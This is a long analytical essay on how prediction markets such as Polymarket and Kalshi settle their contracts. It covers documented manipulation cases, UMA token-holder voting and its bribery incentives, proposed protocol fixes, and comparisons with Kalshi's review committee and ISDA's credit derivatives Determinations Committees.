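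People wrote to Fabian asking for a correction. By his account, the requests turned into death threats when he refused, and one sender blamed him for a coming loss of $900,000. Fabian left the report as it was, went to the police and published the messages. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved.

This attempt at capture failed, but its failure is not very reassuring, because we hear about the people who refuse and probably not about those who give in. Newspapers correct small details every day, so a frightened reporter who changed "missile" to "fragments" would probably leave no sign of why. A consensus rule doesn't help much when only one or two reporters have looked into an impact and everyone else follows them, because the sender can work out whose report matters and find that person's address.

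### A map and a thermometer

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a research organisation in Washington, publishes a map of the front line in Ukraine. Polymarket used it for a contract on whether Russia would capture the town of Myrnohrad by November 15, 2025. Under the contract's rules, the town counted as captured if the map showed Russian control of a particular intersection.

Near the deadline, somebody edited the map to show a Russian advance through the intersection. The contract resolved to Yes, and by the next morning the advance was gone from the map. 404 Media reported that people had traded about $1.3 million on the contract and that some had made returns of up to 33,000%, equivalent to paying about 0.3 cents for a share and receiving a dollar.

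ISW confirmed that the edit was unauthorized and said staff had removed it before normal work began on November 16. It also objected to people using its maps for betting. It didn't say publicly who made the edit or why, so a connection with the contract is likely but unproven.

ISW's analysts may be the best available authority on who holds a Ukrainian town, but the rule relied only on the colour of one spot on a web page at one moment. That made the contract easy to settle, but it also let anyone with editing access decide the outcome for a few hours, even if the other analysts disagreed.

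Polymarket settled its contracts on Paris's daily high temperature with readings from an automatic station that Météo-France, the national weather service, runs at Charles de Gaulle airport. On the evenings of April 6 and April 15, 2026, the readings jumped by 4°C and 5°C, setting the high for each day, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026).

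On April 15 the temperature had reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and was falling. Then it rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes, while humidity dropped sharply. One trader made more than $21,000 by betting that 18°C would not be the day's high. The contracts for the two days attracted about $1.4 million in bets, and each had more than double the usual volume for a Paris temperature contract that month. DL News found that a handful of new accounts had won large bets on both days.

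A daily maximum temperature is an unusually good target for tampering because a single false high reading can set it, even if hundreds of other readings are accurate. By evening the day's high seems settled, so shares in a warmer outcome are cheap.

It is still unclear how somebody might have produced the spikes. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) mentions online guesses about a hair dryer and a lighter. The humidity readings would fit a heat source beside the sensor, because warming air by 5°C without adding moisture lowers its relative humidity by about a quarter. But the readings don't rule out an intrusion into the station's data. Météo-France told DL News that its suspicions rested on physical findings about an instrument and on the sensor data. In its complaint to the airport police, it alleges tampering with an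 automated data processing system.

The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on May 4 and gave it to OFAC, the French police office for combating cybercrime. On July 17 the French gambling regulator, ANJ, still said only that sensors "may have been hacked", in *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026). It added that the Polymarket platforms open to French and European users had no system for verifying their identity. On July 16 it had ordered internet providers to block the site, an order Polymarket was contesting in August, according to Boursorama's *Paris sur la météo, les guerres, la politique* (2026).

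Most of the people who noticed the spikes were outsiders. Traders and independent meteorologists discussed them on a French weather forum. Ruben Hallali, who runs a weather intelligence company, reported them to Météo-France because his company certifies insurance policies that pay out based on the same station's readings. Hallali also said that pilots and air traffic controllers rely on these data for take-offs and landings. Heating a thermometer to win a Polymarket bet may therefore endanger people who have no part in the bet.

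### Moving the price itself

A trader can try to win a bet that the price of bitcoin will rise by buying bitcoin. The purchase raises the price, and the instrument correctly reports the higher price, so the trader doesn't need to tamper with it. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies this strategy in a Polymarket contract that began trading on February 12, 2026. The contract pays a dollar if the price of bitcoin is at least as high at the end of a five-minute window as at the start, and a new window opens every five minutes, day and night.

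The authority for these contracts is Chainlink, an oracle that combines prices from many exchanges. Several data firms each calculate an average price weighted by trading volume. Independent computer operators each take the median of those figures, and the network publishes the median of the operators' results. This protects against a faulty feed from one exchange, but much less against a large purchase, because other traders exploit any price gap between exchanges and so spread the change to all of them within seconds.

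Dai and colleagues compared trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, before and after the contract's launch. Net buying or selling in the last ten seconds of a window rose by about 50%. In windows where Polymarket traders still considered the outcome close to even, the increase was about 3.9 times as large as in the others. About a quarter of the last-second price movement in these close windows reversed within the next ten seconds, which would not be expected if real news had caused it.

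They then selected the 10% of windows (1,613) with the largest burst of trading at the end relative to the rest of the window. When one side's chance on Polymarket was 90% or more just before the close, that side lost 1% of the time in ordinary windows, but 34% of the time when a late burst went against it. A 5-cent share that pays a dollar 34% of the time returns nearly seven times its price on average, before the cost of moving the market.

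These upsets don't prove intent on their own. Any large late purchase pushes the price up, whether the buyer holds a Polymarket contract, is acting on news or is reducing some other risk. Dai and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that professional traders were hedging. When a contract is almost certain to pay, its value barely responds to small changes in the bitcoin price, so there is little to hedge. News is harder to rule out in any single window, and most of the last-second movement did not reverse within ten seconds.

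The profit figures need similar care. The study labels 821 of about 243,000 wallets as manipulators. These wallets made $8.2 million in the suspicious windows and roughly broke even in the rest, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the suspicious windows. But the study applied the label to wallets that made at least $2,000 across at least five suspicious windows. Among so many wallets, some would qualify by luck, and lucky traders would also break even elsewhere. The $8.2 million may therefore include some lucky traders' winnings.

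Stronger evidence came from a new settlement method that Polymarket announced on July 30, a month after the study's first version appeared. From August 14, the five-minute contract settled on the average price over 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds had a sixth of its former effect on the settlement price. The late burst of trading on Binance then fell from 30% above its pre-launch level to 13% above, and it no longer concentrated in close windows. The new method should not have affected this trading if it had been a response to news or a pattern tied to the clock.

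The remaining bursts also stopped deciding outcomes. A side with a 90% chance or better lost 2.5% of the time when a burst went against it, compared with 2.0% when none did. In the study, 921 wallets qualified as manipulators in the eleven weeks before the change. Their profits in suspicious windows fell from $7.4 million to $8,000 in an equally long period afterwards. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because wallets chosen for past winnings tend to do worse later, but that would not explain the change on Binance.

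### Figures that change after publication

Official statistics are harder to falsify than a thermometer reading, but the agencies that produce them routinely revise them. On July 3, 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added 147,000 jobs in June. It revised the figure to a gain of 14,000 on August 1 and to a loss of 13,000 on September 5. A market on whether the economy lost jobs in June would have resolved No on either of the first two figures and Yes on the third.

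The bureau's jobs figures can change without anyone cheating. The first figure is an estimate from incomplete employer survey returns, with a margin of error of more than 100,000 jobs in either direction. The bureau revises it as late replies arrive and recalculates its seasonal adjustments with new data. Later, it also checks the survey against tax records.

A market's rule should use the first scheduled release, identify it by its publication date and state that later revisions don't count. Everyone gets the first figure at the same moment, and the market can pay out that day. Businesses and investors also react to that figure, so it is often the one they want to forecast or insure against. If the rule names only the Bureau of Labor Statistics, traders can argue over whether the first figure or a later revision counts.

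A forecasting platform that wants to find out who understands the economy has less reason to hurry, so it should choose a later release, such as the third monthly estimate, and name it in advance. A developer who trains a forecasting model on old questions should do the same, unless the aim is to predict headlines. In either case, the rule needs a fallback in case the figure is never published. Because of the government shutdown in autumn 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics did not collect the survey data for October's unemployment rate and never published one.

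Waiting for revisions also gives people with power over the agency more time to influence the figures. President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, hours after the August 1 revision and said without evidence that the numbers were rigged. There is no sign that the firing altered the June figure, which got worse in the next report. But a contract that settles on a figure due in a year carries some risk that whoever runs the agency by then will influence the result.

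### Several stations, longer averages and final maps

After the temperature spikes, Polymarket switched its Paris contracts to the station at Le Bourget airport on April 19. The contracts no longer relied on the suspect sensor, but the incentive to tamper remained because a single thermometer still decided the outcome.

Using the median of several stations would be better. Suppose the true highs at three stations are 18.5°C, 18.8°C and 18.9°C, and someone pushes the middle one up to 21.9°C. The mean rises by about a degree, but the median rises by only 0.1. To raise the median further, they would have to tamper with a second station. But if someone changed the Paris readings by breaking into Météo-France's data system, three stations on that system might be no safer than one. Until investigators establish what caused the spikes, nobody can say whether using the median would have worked.

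Even if the contract continues to use only one station, a platform could compare its readings with those from neighbouring stations. If they differed by more than, say, 3°C, the platform could hold back payment and ask the weather service to check. This would keep the original question and draw on meteorologists' ability to spot such anomalies quickly, as they did here. It would delay some payments, and genuine local weather would occasionally trigger a check.

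Averaging over time worked for bitcoin, and it suits any quantity that a manipulator can disturb only briefly. If the temperature on April 15 had been 21.9°C for 12 minutes and 16.9°C for the rest of the hour, the hourly mean would have been 17.9°C. The spike would not have affected a contract settled on the highest hourly mean, because the afternoon had been warmer. Averaging protects less well against someone who can keep up the interference. A bitcoin manipulator could push the price for the whole 60 seconds, but Dai and colleagues found little evidence that anyone had adapted in this way, perhaps because doing so gives other traders longer to sell at the inflated price.

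A longer contract may have a similar effect. Polymarket's fifteen-minute bitcoin contract originally settled on a single price too, yet late trading on Binance rose only about 7% when the contract closed, with no detectable reversal. Over fifteen minutes the price usually moves too far from its starting point for a single push to change the outcome. Averaging, however, would let Polymarket keep the five-minute contract, which its customers evidently like.

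Prices and temperatures can be averaged, but a map needs a final version. ISW could label one edition a day as final after a second analyst had approved it, and Polymarket could ignore every other edition. This would have stopped the Myrnohrad edit, which was gone by the next working day. But ISW has no obligation to help a betting site and has made its objections clear. Polymarket could get most of the benefit on its own by saving the map at a fixed time each day and requiring the same shading in two consecutive editions. Traders would wait an extra day for their money. An insider with authority to approve the final map could still get a false advance through, but would have to leave it in place while colleagues and the two armies' supporters looked at it.

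None of this would have helped Fabian. Reporters' descriptions of a crater can't be averaged, and setting a deadline for the final version would only have told the people threatening him how long they had to press him. Polymarket could have used the Israeli army's statement instead, but an army at war has its own reasons to describe a hit as debris. It is safer to avoid listing contracts that depend on a detail only one or two reporters can supply, or to cap the amount anyone can win on them. Dai and colleagues also suggest position caps for bitcoin contracts. The cap would have to be low, because if a gambler caused the Paris readings, $21,000 may have been enough to motivate tampering with an airport thermometer.

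## Votes by token holders

Unlike newspapers and weather services, the people who vote on Polymarket's disputed questions volunteered for the job and earn money from it. To vote, they must own UMA, a cryptocurrency that anyone can buy. Polymarket adopted this system in 2022. Chepkova reports in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (2026) that handing disputes to outsiders strengthened Polymarket's argument that it ran a decentralized offshore platform beyond the CFTC's jurisdiction.

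### From proposal to vote

Once a market's outcome seems clear, someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750. If nobody disputes the answer during a fixed challenge window, it becomes final. Anyone can dispute it by posting an equal bond, and whoever turns out to be wrong loses their bond.

After the first dispute, Polymarket's software discards the proposal and requests a new one instead of sending the market to a vote, so a careless proposal or a frivolous objection need not delay the market for days. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* finds that the median wait for the new proposal is between 5 and 48 minutes, depending on the version of the software. If someone disputes that proposal too, the question goes to a vote of UMA's token holders, and the median time to settlement is another 2.8 to 3.7 days.

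The bonds discourage careless proposals and objections, but they are small compared with the larger bets. A trader who would collect $100,000 if the verdict changed profits on average from filing a $750 dispute if it has more than about a 0.75% chance of changing the verdict.

Voters first lock up, or stake, their tokens, and each staked token carries one vote. They can answer Yes, No, "unknown" (which pays 50 cents to each side) or "too early". Each voter submits a cryptographic code that hides their answer, then reveals the answer in a second round. An answer needs 65% of the votes to win. Voters on the losing side forfeit part of their stake to the winners, and those who don't vote also pay a penalty.

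Sealing the ballots keeps others from reading them early, but voters can still announce how they will vote. They debate each question on the chat service Discord, where the large holder in the Trump–Xi market declared support for Yes.

In most votes, token holders decide that someone tried to settle the question too early. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* examines 3,323 UMA decisions from before June 2026 and finds that 54% were "too early", 25% Yes, 19% No and 2% "unknown".

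In Augur, an older blockchain prediction market, token holders commit stake to the outcome they support, and opponents can challenge it by committing stake to another. As a last resort, the token splits into rival versions and each holder must choose one. The version attached to a false outcome should then become nearly worthless, because few people would want to trade on a platform that pays the wrong side. UMA has no such split, so its vote is final.

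### How often people dispute an answer

Polymarket told Devor that only 0.21% of its markets had triggered a UMA vote over the previous 12 months. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* finds one dispute per 100 proposals up to November 2025. A newer dataset in *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a rate one-fifth as high.

| What is counted | Out of | Period | Rate | Source |
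|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,604 disputes | 159,447 proposals | To November 30, 2025 | 1.0% | *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* |
| 4,334 disputes | 2,123,464 proposals | To August 31, 2026 | 0.20% | Jia and colleagues |
| UMA votes | All Polymarket markets | 12 months to May 2026 | 0.21% | Polymarket, quoted by Devor |

The first and last rates measure different things. Most disputes end when the second proposal goes unchallenged. Of the 1,604 disputes, only 253 challenged a proposal made after a reset, the kind of dispute that can lead to a vote. Those 253 disputes amount to about 0.16% of all proposals, close to Polymarket's figure for votes.

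The two rates per proposal differ mainly because Polymarket grew. If both datasets cover the same contracts, people made nearly two million proposals between December 2025 and August 2026 and disputed about 0.14% of them. Polymarket now lists many routine markets that nobody has reason to contest, so the dispute rate can fall while the voters' workload rises.

And it did rise. Devor counts 354 votes on Polymarket questions in March 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier. By the middle of May, more than 1,150 markets had gone to arbitration that year, which Chepkova notes was already above the total for 2025. Bloomberg found that 230 contracts went through the process in April, up from 79 six months earlier, according to Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes*. People had traded more than $1 billion worth of those 230 contracts.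 (A market can return for another vote after a verdict of "too early", which may be one reason why Devor's monthly count of votes is higher than Bloomberg's count of contracts.)

In August 2025 Polymarket began using a version of UMA's software that can restrict proposals to a list of approved addresses. Up to that November, people disputed 0.26% of first proposals made through it. The rate for the previous version was 1.4%, ranging from 0.8% to 2.6% across the three generations of Polymarket's contracts that used it. Experienced proposers are probably less likely to propose an answer too early, which is the most common mistake. But Polymarket's mix of markets also changed, and *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* could not establish which requests enforced the list, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the list.

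Proposals are also concentrated. One address made 66% of those submitted through the new version in September 2025 and 45% in November. From September to November, between 99.8% and 99.9% of first proposals matched the final answer. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because an unchallenged proposal becomes the final answer. In practice, the authority for most markets is a handful of proposers, checked by anyone willing to challenge them.

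### Paying people to agree

UMA's software can't check whether Trump spoke to Xi, so it rewards voters for voting with the winning side rather than for being right. *SoK* (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025), a survey of blockchain prediction markets, explains why this often works. If people must give matching answers, the truth is usually the most obvious one to choose. Economists call such an answer a Schelling point. If voters all expect each other to report the truth, each has a financial reason to report it too.

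Suppose a voter thinks Yes will win with probability m. Voters on the winning side gain g, and those on the losing side lose l. If the voter's own vote is too small to change the result, voting Yes earns mg − (1 − m)l on average, while voting No earns (1 − m)g − ml. The advantage of voting Yes is therefore

**(2m − 1)(g + l)**

This is positive whenever m, the voter's guess about other voters, is above one half. The truth matters only if it affects m. When the facts are plain, m will be close to one for the true answer. When the facts are unclear, or a large holder has publicly backed the false answer, a voter who knows the truth may do better by voting for the false answer. Rahman and colleagues compare this to a Keynesian beauty contest, in which judges earn a prize for choosing the contestant that the other judges choose.

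The formula also shows that heavier penalties can't solve the problem alone, because raising l gives voters a stronger reason to follow the expected majority, whichever answer it favours. The penalties discourage voting against whichever outcome wins, although Polymarket told Devor that they create "strong financial disincentives to vote against a verifiable outcome".

In 2015 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described a bribe that costs nothing when it succeeds. Suppose each voter on the winning side gains $10 and each voter on the losing side loses $10. A briber promises $21 to everyone who votes for the false answer, payable only if that answer loses. A voter then faces these payoffs:

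| | False answer wins | True answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for the false answer | +$10 | −$10 + $21 = +$11 |
| Vote for the true answer | −$10 | +$10 |

Voting for the false answer pays better in both columns. Voters who care only about this money will all choose it, so the false answer wins and the briber owes nothing.

The briber does need enough money to make the promise credible, for example $21,000 for 1,000 voters, and could lock it in a program that pays out automatically. Sealed ballots offer little protection, because voters open them afterwards and can then prove how they voted. But some voters will care about the truth or about the value of their tokens, and traders who would lose from a false verdict could offer a rival bribe. Critics describe a simpler practice at UMA, in which people bet on a question and then vote on it.

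### The price of a false verdict

Suppose the facts clearly favour No and Yes shares have fallen to 2 cents. A trader can buy two million of them for $40,000. If the vote goes to Yes, the shares pay $2 million, a profit of $1.96 million. A trader who can control the vote would therefore profit from voting falsely unless they lost a stake worth more than $1.96 million for doing so.

More generally, suppose an attacker can buy n losing shares at price x. Let W be the value of all the stake that votes, let α be the fraction needed to win, and let λ be the fraction of their stake that false voters lose. The attack doesn't pay if

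**λαW ≥ n(1 − x)**

If false voters need 65% of the votes and lose their whole stake (λ = 1), about $3 million of voting stake is enough to protect the example market. If they lose only a tenth of their stake, it takes about $30 million, and if they lose nothing, no amount is enough.

UMA's vote is final, so if an attack succeeds, the winning side counts as correct and collects penalties from the people who told the truth. Attackers lose stake only if their attack fails.

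The remaining deterrent is the damage an attack does to the token's value. When Devor wrote in May 2026, UMA traded at 51 cents and all the tokens together were worth about $46 million. A coalition holding 65% of them would have had about $30 million in UMA, so a price fall of 6.6% would have wiped out a $1.96 million profit. The deterrent is much weaker for an attacker who holds 10% of the tokens and persuades others to follow. The other holders bear most of the loss, and the price would have to fall by 43% to cancel the same profit. An attacker also needs fewer tokens when some holders don't vote, and Rahman and colleagues warn of a spiral in which each successful attack lowers the token's price and makes the next one cheaper.

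Open interest, the value of the positions people still hold in a market, is a better guide to what an attacker could win than the amount traded, because one share can change hands many times but pays out only once. Critics often compare the token's value with the amount traded, which exaggerates the danger. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*, for example, compares UMA's market value of $95 million with $242 million in trades on Zelensky's suit.

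*The Oracle Is Not Enough* measures open interest in 3,029 disputed Polymarket markets. In 24 of them, open interest was larger than the stake needed to control the vote, so an attack might have been profitable even if UMA had confiscated every token used in it. These are less than 1% of the disputed markets, but an attacker can choose to target them.

### The Ukraine minerals market

In March 2025, Polymarket had a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April, with about $7 million traded. Someone proposed resolving it as Yes before the deadline, although the two governments had not reached an agreement that met the market's rule. Others disputed the proposal, and the question went to a vote of UMA token holders.

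The right answer was "too early", but the token holders voted Yes, and Polymarket paid the people who had bet that there would be a deal. The two countries did not sign one until April 30, a month after the deadline.

Press reports at the time attributed about five million tokens, roughly a quarter of the votes, to one holder using three accounts. Polymarket called the episode unprecedented but refused to give refunds, saying the market had not malfunctioned.

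A quarter of the votes isn't enough to meet a 65% threshold, so another 40% had to come from the remaining 75%. That means more than half of the other votes also went to Yes. Some voters may have sincerely thought that the news amounted to an agreement. Rahman and colleagues instead use the case to illustrate that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth once large holders have visibly backed a false answer. The penalties would have given them good reason to be afraid, since the people who voted correctly ended up on the losing side.

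We can't tell from the verdict alone how many voters had bets on Yes, how many made a mistake, and how many followed the largest holder. The voters' reasons made no difference to the traders who lost money, because they had nobody to appeal to.

Polymarket has sometimes stepped in when it disagreed with a UMA vote. In 2024 UMA's voters decided that Barron Trump had not been involved in launching a cryptocurrency called DJT. Polymarket questioned the result and promised a "near-term solution", according to DL News' *Polymarket slams vote on Barron Trump, DJT token*. Devor reports that Polymarket once refunded traders after a vote, apparently this one, and announced, "We firmly believe that UMA got this resolution wrong." A trader who relies on Polymarket to correct UMA therefore has to guess whether it will.

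### Who votes

UMA token holders are anonymous, but the blockchain records their votes and Polymarket's trades, so outsiders can look for wallets that appear in both. Three news organizations published such analyses in 2026.

*The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (2026), by Osipovich and Kessler for the *Wall Street Journal*, investigated the voters. According to Chepkova's summary of the findings, at least 60% of active UMA voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts, and in about one in five disputes, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power.

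Devor, writing for *Barron's*, took a random sample of 50 markets that UMA had settled over four months. In 36 of them, or 72%, at least one voter had an active bet on the market. In all 36, the votes matched the bets.

Bloomberg found that nine wallets had cast about half of all votes on Polymarket's questions over three years, according to Outlook Money. Rahman and colleagues find a similar pattern at a single point in time, when the top five wallets had 45.6% of the votes and the top 13 had more than 65%, enough to pass any verdict they agreed on. One person can own several wallets, and several people can pool their tokens in one, so these figures don't show how many people control the votes.

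The *Journal*'s 60% of voters is higher than the one in five disputes because many people with a Polymarket account will have no bet on the question before them. The gap between one in five and the 72% in *Barron's* is harder to explain. A sample of 50 is small, but sampling error would usually leave the true figure between about 58% and 83%.

The two analyses probably differ in which markets they covered and in how they linked wallets to bets. *Barron's* counted any active bet, while the *Journal*'s "direct financial stake" may have been a stricter test. Small differences matter a lot because a market is counted if even one voter has a bet on it. If 100 people vote on each market and each independently has a 0.22% chance of having a detectable bet, about 20% of markets will have at least one conflicted voter. If the chance is 1.3%, about 73% will.

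Neither figure measures how often conflicted voters changed a result. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Devor that they had not changed any. Anyone could check this by recounting without those votes, but a recount would miss the influence large holders have on other people's votes, as when one announcement moved the Trump–Xi market. The perfect match between bets and votes is also weaker evidence of bad faith than it looks, because somebody who sincerely believes the answer is Yes will buy Yes shares and vote Yes.

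UMA.rocks, a group of UMA voters, removed a prominent member known as Scout over allegations of market manipulation. Scout admitted that he regularly voted on markets in which he had positions. He told the *Journal* that the only alternative to traders with conflicts was "morons with no conflict of interest". He has a point about expertise, because the people who best know a market's rule and the relevant facts have often bet on it. But it would be odd to let a judge rule on a trial he had bet on, however well he knew the case. A ban on voting in markets where the voter has a position would also be hard to enforce, because a voter can bet from a second wallet that nobody has linked to the first.

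Polymarket's main defence is that votes are rare and that UMA makes decisions transparent without "relying on a single centralized decision maker". Both claims are partly fair. Reporters were able to find the conflicts because the votes are public. But a market goes to a vote when people disagree about the answer and care enough to post bonds, so a low overall rate does little to reassure traders in those markets.

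Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, has called the process "messy" and indicated that improvements are coming, according to Chepkova. The biggest change so far has been the list of approved proposers, which doesn't change who votes. CryptoRank's *Nine Wallets Hold Decisive Power Over Polymarket Dispute Outcomes, Report Finds* notes that Risk Labs, the organization behind UMA, has paused the governance reforms it promised. Polymarket's separate US exchange doesn't use UMA.

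Rahman and colleagues suggest drawing a random panel of voters for each question, perhaps by expertise. Each appeal would require a higher bond and go to a larger panel. Large token holders would not know in advance whether their votes would count, so it would be harder for them to lead other voters. However, someone with most of the tokens would still control most panels.

### Adding a second tier

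*The Oracle Is Not Enough* proposes a protocol that keeps the token vote but adds a higher authority that can punish people who voted for a false answer after that answer has won. This raises λ from zero to one in the condition above.

Proposals and disputes work much as they do now. Before a vote, the protocol uses open interest to estimate the most that anyone could gain from a false verdict, then divides that gain by the share of votes needed to win. For a gain of $1.96 million and a threshold of 65%, the result is about $3 million. Voters choose how much stake to commit to the question, and the vote goes ahead only if their total stake is at least as large as the result.

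Traders receive their payouts immediately after the verdict, but the stakes of the people who voted for it stay locked during a review period. Anyone can post a bond and appeal to the second tier. If the second tier finds that the verdict was wrong, the original payouts are not reversed, but the people who voted for it lose their stakes, which are used to compensate the traders they harmed.

Voters can commit the same stake to several markets at once, so the protocol also checks that each voter has enough to cover their share of what all those markets need. For example, somebody with $1 million could be the only backer of one market that needs $600,000, but not of two such markets. If the commitments pass both checks, no group of voters can gain more from false verdicts than it loses in stake. The proof divides the gain from each false verdict among the people who voted for it, in proportion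 to the stake they used. The two checks ensure that nobody's share of the gain is larger than their loss.

Honest voters need a reason to take part, because checking an answer takes time. The protocol sets a fixed reward for each market and divides it among voters in proportion to their stake. A simulation with historical data from Polymarket and UMA tests three average costs for checking an answer: 20 cents with help from AI, $1 for about five minutes of human work, and $4 for about twenty minutes. In 99% of the markets with enough stake behind them, the total reward needed was at most about $20 at the lowest cost, $120 at the middle one and $480 at the highest, so a single forfeited $750 bond would cover any of these amounts.

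The rewards are low partly because one or a few large holders can often supply all the stake a market needs. The protocol therefore does little to reduce the concentration that the news organizations found, but it makes large holders more accountable, which may be the more practical aim.

The simulation also leaves out what voters could earn by using their money elsewhere. At 5% a year, locking up $3 million for the 48 hours assumed in the study costs about $820, more than the largest of the three rewards. For a market that needs only $100,000 of stake, the cost is about $27, so this is a problem mainly for the biggest markets.

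The model also assumes that every voter has checked the facts. It excludes voters who copy a large holder instead, even though such copying is one of the main worries about UMA.

Most importantly, the guarantee depends on somebody appealing every manipulated verdict and on the second tier always punishing the right people. If the second tier catches only 80% of false verdicts, the example market needs about $3.8 million of stake instead of $3 million, which is manageable. But if an attacker can bribe the second tier for $100,000, the stake provides almost no protection.

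An unreliable second tier would also deter honest voters. Someone who must commit $3 million to earn $120 should refuse to vote if the chance of losing it all by mistake is more than 1 in 25,000.

The study doesn't specify who should fill this role. Polymarket could do it, but it would need to handle appeals more predictably than it did in the DJT and minerals markets, and it would lose some of the distance from verdicts that it sought by using UMA. An outside panel would keep more of that distance, but somebody would have to appoint and pay it.

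The guarantee covers only questions with one correct answer that voters can verify from public evidence. It would have suited the minerals market, where anyone could see that there was no agreement yet. It would have been much less useful in the disputes over Zelensky's suit and Strategy's bitcoin sale, where people knew what had happened but disagreed about what the rule meant. If the rule supported both readings, it would be hard to justify taking a voter's stake for choosing the wrong one.

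## Expert panels and paid auditors

A small panel of named experts is the obvious alternative to a vote among anonymous token holders. Experts can know the subject, explain their reasons and have reputations to lose, but somebody has to choose them and usually somebody has to pay them.

The case for experts is partly arithmetic. If three experts each get the right answer 90% of the time, independently, their majority is right 97% of the time. A vote among 101 people who are each right 55% of the time is right about 84% of the time, and with 1,001 such voters the figure rises to 99.9%. But if each voter is right only 45% of the time on a harder question, the majority of 101 is right about 16% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure. So an expert panel is most useful where untrained people tend towards the wrong answer. It also helps where voters copy one another or have bets on the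 result, because their votes are then not independent. But someone can capture a panel of three by winning over two of its members.

### Kalshi's staff and its committee

Employees decide most outcomes at Kalshi. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes an internal team that checks each outcome against the source named in the contract, such as a government statistic or a league result. An Outcome Review Committee takes the ambiguous cases. Kalshi's January 2025 rulebook (Kalshi, 2025) provides for this committee in the same rule as the exchange's disciplinary panel and appeals committee.

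The committee can set a contract's settlement price as well as decide what happened. Some of Kalshi's contracts on competitions pay out at the last traded price if the organisers cancel the event. If no such price exists, or Kalshi considers it unfair, the committee makes what Kalshi calls "a binding determination of fair allocation". DeFi Rate reports that after the dispute over Khamenei's death, Kalshi filed a rule change that also lets the committee set a fair settlement value when the subject of a contract dies.

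Kalshi collects fees whichever side wins, so its staff have less reason to favor one answer than a UMA voter who has bet on the outcome. But an affiliate, Kalshi Trading, trades on the exchange, and a verdict that angers customers can cost the company money even when the rule supports the verdict, as with the $2.2 million in Khamenei reimbursements. Kota mainly objects that traders have to trust a single company.

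Researchers also reuse decisions made by Kalshi's staff. Kota tested AI models on 1,189 past Kalshi questions and treated the staff's decision on each as the correct answer. If the staff had decided a question wrongly, the test would have counted a model's correct answer as an error.

### Banks that rule on their own contracts

A credit default swap works like insurance on a debt. The buyer pays premiums, and the seller pays out if the borrower suffers a credit event, such as bankruptcy or a missed payment. An auction establishes what the borrower's debt is still worth, and the seller pays the buyer the difference between that and face value. If the auction price is 30% of face value, the seller of a $10 million swap pays $7 million.

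Before 2009, each buyer of credit protection had to notify each of its sellers that a credit event had occurred, and any seller could dispute it. Many firms had bought protection from one party and sold it to another, so one dispute could hold up a chain of payments. Five regional Determinations Committees now make a single decision on whether a credit event has occurred for everyone who trades on the standard terms. The fullest account of how they work is *Function, Governance and Membership of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024), which the law firm Linklaters wrote for the industry's trade body, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA).

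The members are firms that trade the swaps. Under the rules, dealers are chosen largely by trading volume, and each committee is meant to have ten of them plus five non-dealers, such as hedge funds. Fewer firms now want the job. According to DC Administration Services' *DC Secretary Announces Annual Determinations Committees Outcome* (2026), seven global banks and three investment firms (Citadel, Elliott and PIMCO) vote on all five committees, and Mizuho, a Japanese bank, votes on four. Two clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers, take part without a vote.

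A committee needs at least 80% of the votes to find that a credit event has or has not occurred. ISDA (2012) presented this threshold as a safeguard against control by either buyers or sellers of protection. A full committee of fifteen needs twelve votes, so its ten dealers cannot decide alone and any four members can block a decision. A committee of eleven needs nine votes, so its eight dealers still cannot decide alone, but any three members can block a decision.

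If a vote falls short of 80%, three independent reviewers hear written and oral arguments and give a binding answer. This had happened four times by April 2024. Most questions are much easier. The committees dealt with 142 questions in the five years before the Linklaters review, about 20% of them within a week and 57% within 30 days.

The committees have settled in advance what evidence counts and how to read the text, two problems that also arise with Polymarket's rules. Members may use only information that is public or that they can publish, so a committee may be unable to find that a borrower defaulted even when it did. The people who attend are nearly always lawyers, and they interpret the definitions as an English or New York court would, considering context and commercial purpose but not what the drafters privately intended. Linklaters opposed letting them also weigh "market expectations"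 or the interests of the market, because nobody could then predict a decision from the contract.

### The Novo Banco ruling

In August 2014 the Bank of Portugal split the failing Banco Espírito Santo and put its healthy business into a new bank, Novo Banco. On December 29, 2015 the Bank of Portugal announced that it would transfer certain Novo Banco bonds back to the failed bank. Euromoney's *Portugal problem stumps Isda* puts the swaps outstanding on Novo Banco at $432 million. The committee for Europe, the Middle East and Africa had to decide whether the transfer was a "Governmental Intervention", a credit event meant for state rescues of banks, but neither answer received the required 12 of 15 votes.

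The question went to a former appeal judge, Sir Bernard Rix, and two senior barristers (External Review Panel of the ISDA EMEA Determinations Committee, *Novo Banco External Review*, 2016). One barrister argued for Yes and another for No. The reviewers unanimously decided on No on February 15, about seven weeks after the announcement. Clifford Chance's *Credit Default Swaps, Governmental Intervention and the ISDA Determinations Committee* (2016) describes this as the panel's first decision.

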